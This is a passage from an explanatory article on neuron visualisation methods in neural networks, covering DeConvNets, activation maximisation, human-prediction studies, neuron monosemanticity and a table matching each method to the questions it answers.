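They also compared the file sizes of the heatmaps, reasoning that a good heatmap marks only what is relevant and so should compress well. On ImageNet photographs, the average PNG file was 177 KB for the gradient, 164 KB for the DeConvNet and 154 KB for LRP. File size is weak evidence of accuracy, since a blank image would compress better than any of these heatmaps.

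The same formula would work for a hidden neuron, with its activation as f instead of a class score. The test would need a control that ranks the squares using another neuron at the same position. If destroying squares in that order lowers the chosen neuron's activation just as much, the DeConvNet has found an important part of the photograph but nothing specific to the chosen neuron.

### Building an image instead of copying one

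Activation maximisation can answer a question that no test on a single photograph can: which of all possible images activates the neuron most? Mahendran and Vedaldi look for what they call a natural pre-image, an image that looks natural and has some chosen effect on the network. They want it to look natural because training leaves a network's behaviour essentially unspecified on other kinds of image. To visualise a neuron, they search for the image x that minimises

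R(x) + V(x) − C·a(x)/Z

where a(x) is the neuron's activation and Z is a constant that sets its scale. R(x) penalises extreme pixel values and V(x) penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Together these penalties form the image prior, a rough description of what photographs are like. C sets how much the activation counts against the prior.

Because the search uses no photograph, any arrangement in the finished image, such as two eyes above a nose, comes from the network, the prior and the starting point.

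The same method can also invert a layer. The last term then measures how far the layer's output for x is from its output for a given photograph. Running the search several times shows how much the images can differ while the layer's output stays nearly the same, which directly shows what information the layer has lost.

But the prior can change the image even when the neuron stays the same. In the five-pixel network, suppose we maximise Cz minus the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A single jump of height h on the left adds Ch and subtracts h², so the best height is C/2. The search produces a jump of 2 when C = 4 and a jump of 5 when C = 10. A viewer who saw only the first image might conclude that z responds most strongly to gentle rises, although z keeps increasing as the jump grows to 5. Mahendran and Vedaldi show a similar effect in AlexNet, where shifting the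 image at random during the search gave larger and crisper structures for the "tree frog" neuron.

A single image is also a poor summary of a neuron that responds to several things. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune criticise earlier methods for assuming that each neuron detects only one type of feature. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah and colleagues, describes a later version of activation maximisation that can produce a set of deliberately varied images.

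### Pictures that someone can manipulate

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the owner of a network can make activation maximisation produce an image of almost anything. They took one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts, and added a small classifier that detects whether the input is a photograph or an image from activation maximisation. A new unit receives the feather unit's activation for photographs and the donut unit's activation otherwise. The new unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, even though activation maximisation produces an image of a donut for it.

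The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues changed the pictures for the whole last layer of InceptionV1, the network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another technique, they made all 512 units in a layer of ResNet50 produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

This trick also affects a DeConvNet, even though a DeConvNet starts from a photograph. The new unit adds up two branches, one of which is always silent. On a photograph of feathers, the gradient passes only through the active branch. The DeConvNet ignores ReLU masks, so it sends the signal down both. The donut unit's filters then contribute to the DeConvNet's picture, although the donut unit has no effect on the new unit when the input is a photograph.

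Geirhos and colleagues formally define a method as unreliable if it can give the same picture for two units that behave differently. The DeConvNet meets this definition even when no one has tampered with the network. In the five-pixel network, it gives the same picture for ReLU(p₁ − p₂) and ReLU(3p₁ − 2p₂).

Geirhos and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. If an image made for the class "cat" shows what the network detects in photographs of cats, the image and the photographs should activate similar units in the layers before the output. The team found that the network processes the artificial images largely along different paths, and concluded that activation maximisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. The method can still correctly identify which images produce the highest activation, but those images may be a poor guide to why the neuron fires on a photograph,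 which is what a DeConvNet is supposed to show.

Activation maximisation and the DeConvNet can disagree about the same network. In *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG*, Truong, Makeig and Delorme (2021) applied both to a network that predicts a person's sex from two seconds of electrical brain activity. For the deeper convolutional layers, activation maximisation emphasised slow rhythms of roughly 4 to 10 cycles per second, while the DeConvNet's reconstructions were spread much more evenly over the frequencies. Truong and colleagues don't test which result is right for the individual filters. They could test this by removing a band of frequencies from the recordings and measuring how each filter's activation changes.

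They also looked for the recordings that activated the output neurons most. One of the recordings that most strongly activated the "female" neuron contained large drifts, probably from eye movements. So real examples can also mislead if the strongest one is atypical.

### Asking people to predict activations

A picture can pass a test on the network even if people learn nothing from it. Some experiments test this directly by having people predict a feature map's activation. The table compares two of them by the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%.

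| Study | What people had to choose | No examples | Images from activation maximisation | Natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | Which of two photographs activates the feature map strongly | Close to 50 | 82 | 92 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | Which of two partly covered copies of a photograph activates it more | 60 | 67 | 66–67 |

People were more accurate, more confident and almost four seconds faster with photographs than with activation maximisation images, although Borowski and colleagues had expected the photographs to be an easy baseline to beat. The first experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave a similar result, with 91% accuracy for photographs against 72%. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. It also made little difference whether the researchers picked feature maps that looked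 easy to interpret or chose them at random.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the new images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. This is reasonable for most uses, but a neuron's input preference concerns all possible images, so the experiment can't show which method is best at finding it.

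People can also choose correctly for the wrong reason. If a feature map responds to dogs' eyes, someone who thinks it responds to whole dogs will still pick the photograph with a dog in it. The 2021 experiment made this harder by showing two copies of the same scene, each with a square hiding a different part. The benefit of seeing examples shrank to about seven percentage points, and the kind of example made no significant difference. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants.

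Always choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible gives 63% accuracy without any information about the feature map, which makes even those seven points look modest. Much of what people get right in this task may therefore come from knowing what is generally important in photographs.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the easier task on nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about 767 units. Photographs worked better than activation maximisation in every network tested with both. With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, regardless of the network's age or size. Accuracy fell sharply when the two photographs in a question were closer in how strongly they activated the unit, so the 80% describes how well people recognise extreme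 cases.

None of these three studies showed participants a DeConvNet picture. Such a picture could help more in the harder task. The 2021 study assigned each person to a single kind of example so that later researchers could add other methods without repeating the old trials.

A fair test of DeConvNet pictures would need three groups of people. One group would see only the photographs, another would also see the neuron's DeConvNet pictures, and the third would see the photographs with pictures that start from a different neuron at the same position. If the correct pictures help no more than the mismatched ones, people are benefiting from a sharper view of the photograph and learning nothing extra about the neuron.

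In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to written descriptions of neurons in language models. They judge a description partly by how well it predicts when the neuron fires.

### Whether a neuron has one preference

All these methods work better if a neuron has a single preference. The standard counterexample to a single preference is a neuron in InceptionV1 that Anthropic (2023) described as responding to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread such examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, DeConvNet could add to the confusion, because pictures that copy a cat's outlines from one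 photograph and a car's from another would make one preference look like two. Other neurons in the same network seem simpler. *Curve Detectors* (2020), an earlier paper by Cammarata and others, describes some that respond to curves and have no meaningful second function.

The newest figures come from language models. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the hypothesis little more than a hunch. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in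 about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas a DeConvNet picture concerns the neuron's input. One of their neurons adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote one of the Gospels. Because unrelated inputs trigger the same effect, a method that shows only what makes this neuron fire would still need more than one picture.

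### Which method answers which question

The table matches the methods to the four meanings of "What does this neuron respond to?" It includes PatternNet, which replaces a network's filters with patterns estimated from data.

| Method | What in this image caused the activation? | Which small change would alter it? | Which of all possible images activate the neuron most? | What information does the layer keep? |
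|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeConvNet | Partly: it can locate what raised the activation, but omits what lowered it and depends little on the neuron in deep layers | Not reliably | Only indirectly, through the choice of photographs | No |
| Gradient | Partly: multiplied by the pixel values, it divides up the activation if the layers add no constants | Yes | No, but following it step by step can lead to an answer | No |
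| Guided backpropagation | Partly: it avoids false support from silent units, but omits what lowered the activation | Not reliably | No | No |
| LRP | Yes, if "cause" means a share of the activation, though some versions barely depend on the class | No | No | No |
| Covering parts of the image | Yes for the location, but not for the exact structure | No, it tests large changes | No | No |
| Activation maximisation | No | No | Yes, but the prior and the starting image affect the result | No |
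| Strongly activating photographs | Only by comparing several of them | No | Only among the photographs searched | No |
| PatternNet | Partly: it shows what usually accompanies the activation, which may not be what the neuron uses | No | No | Partly: a pattern gives a linear guess at the input from one neuron's output |
| Network inversion | No | No | No | Yes, but the prior or the trained decoder fills in missing detail |
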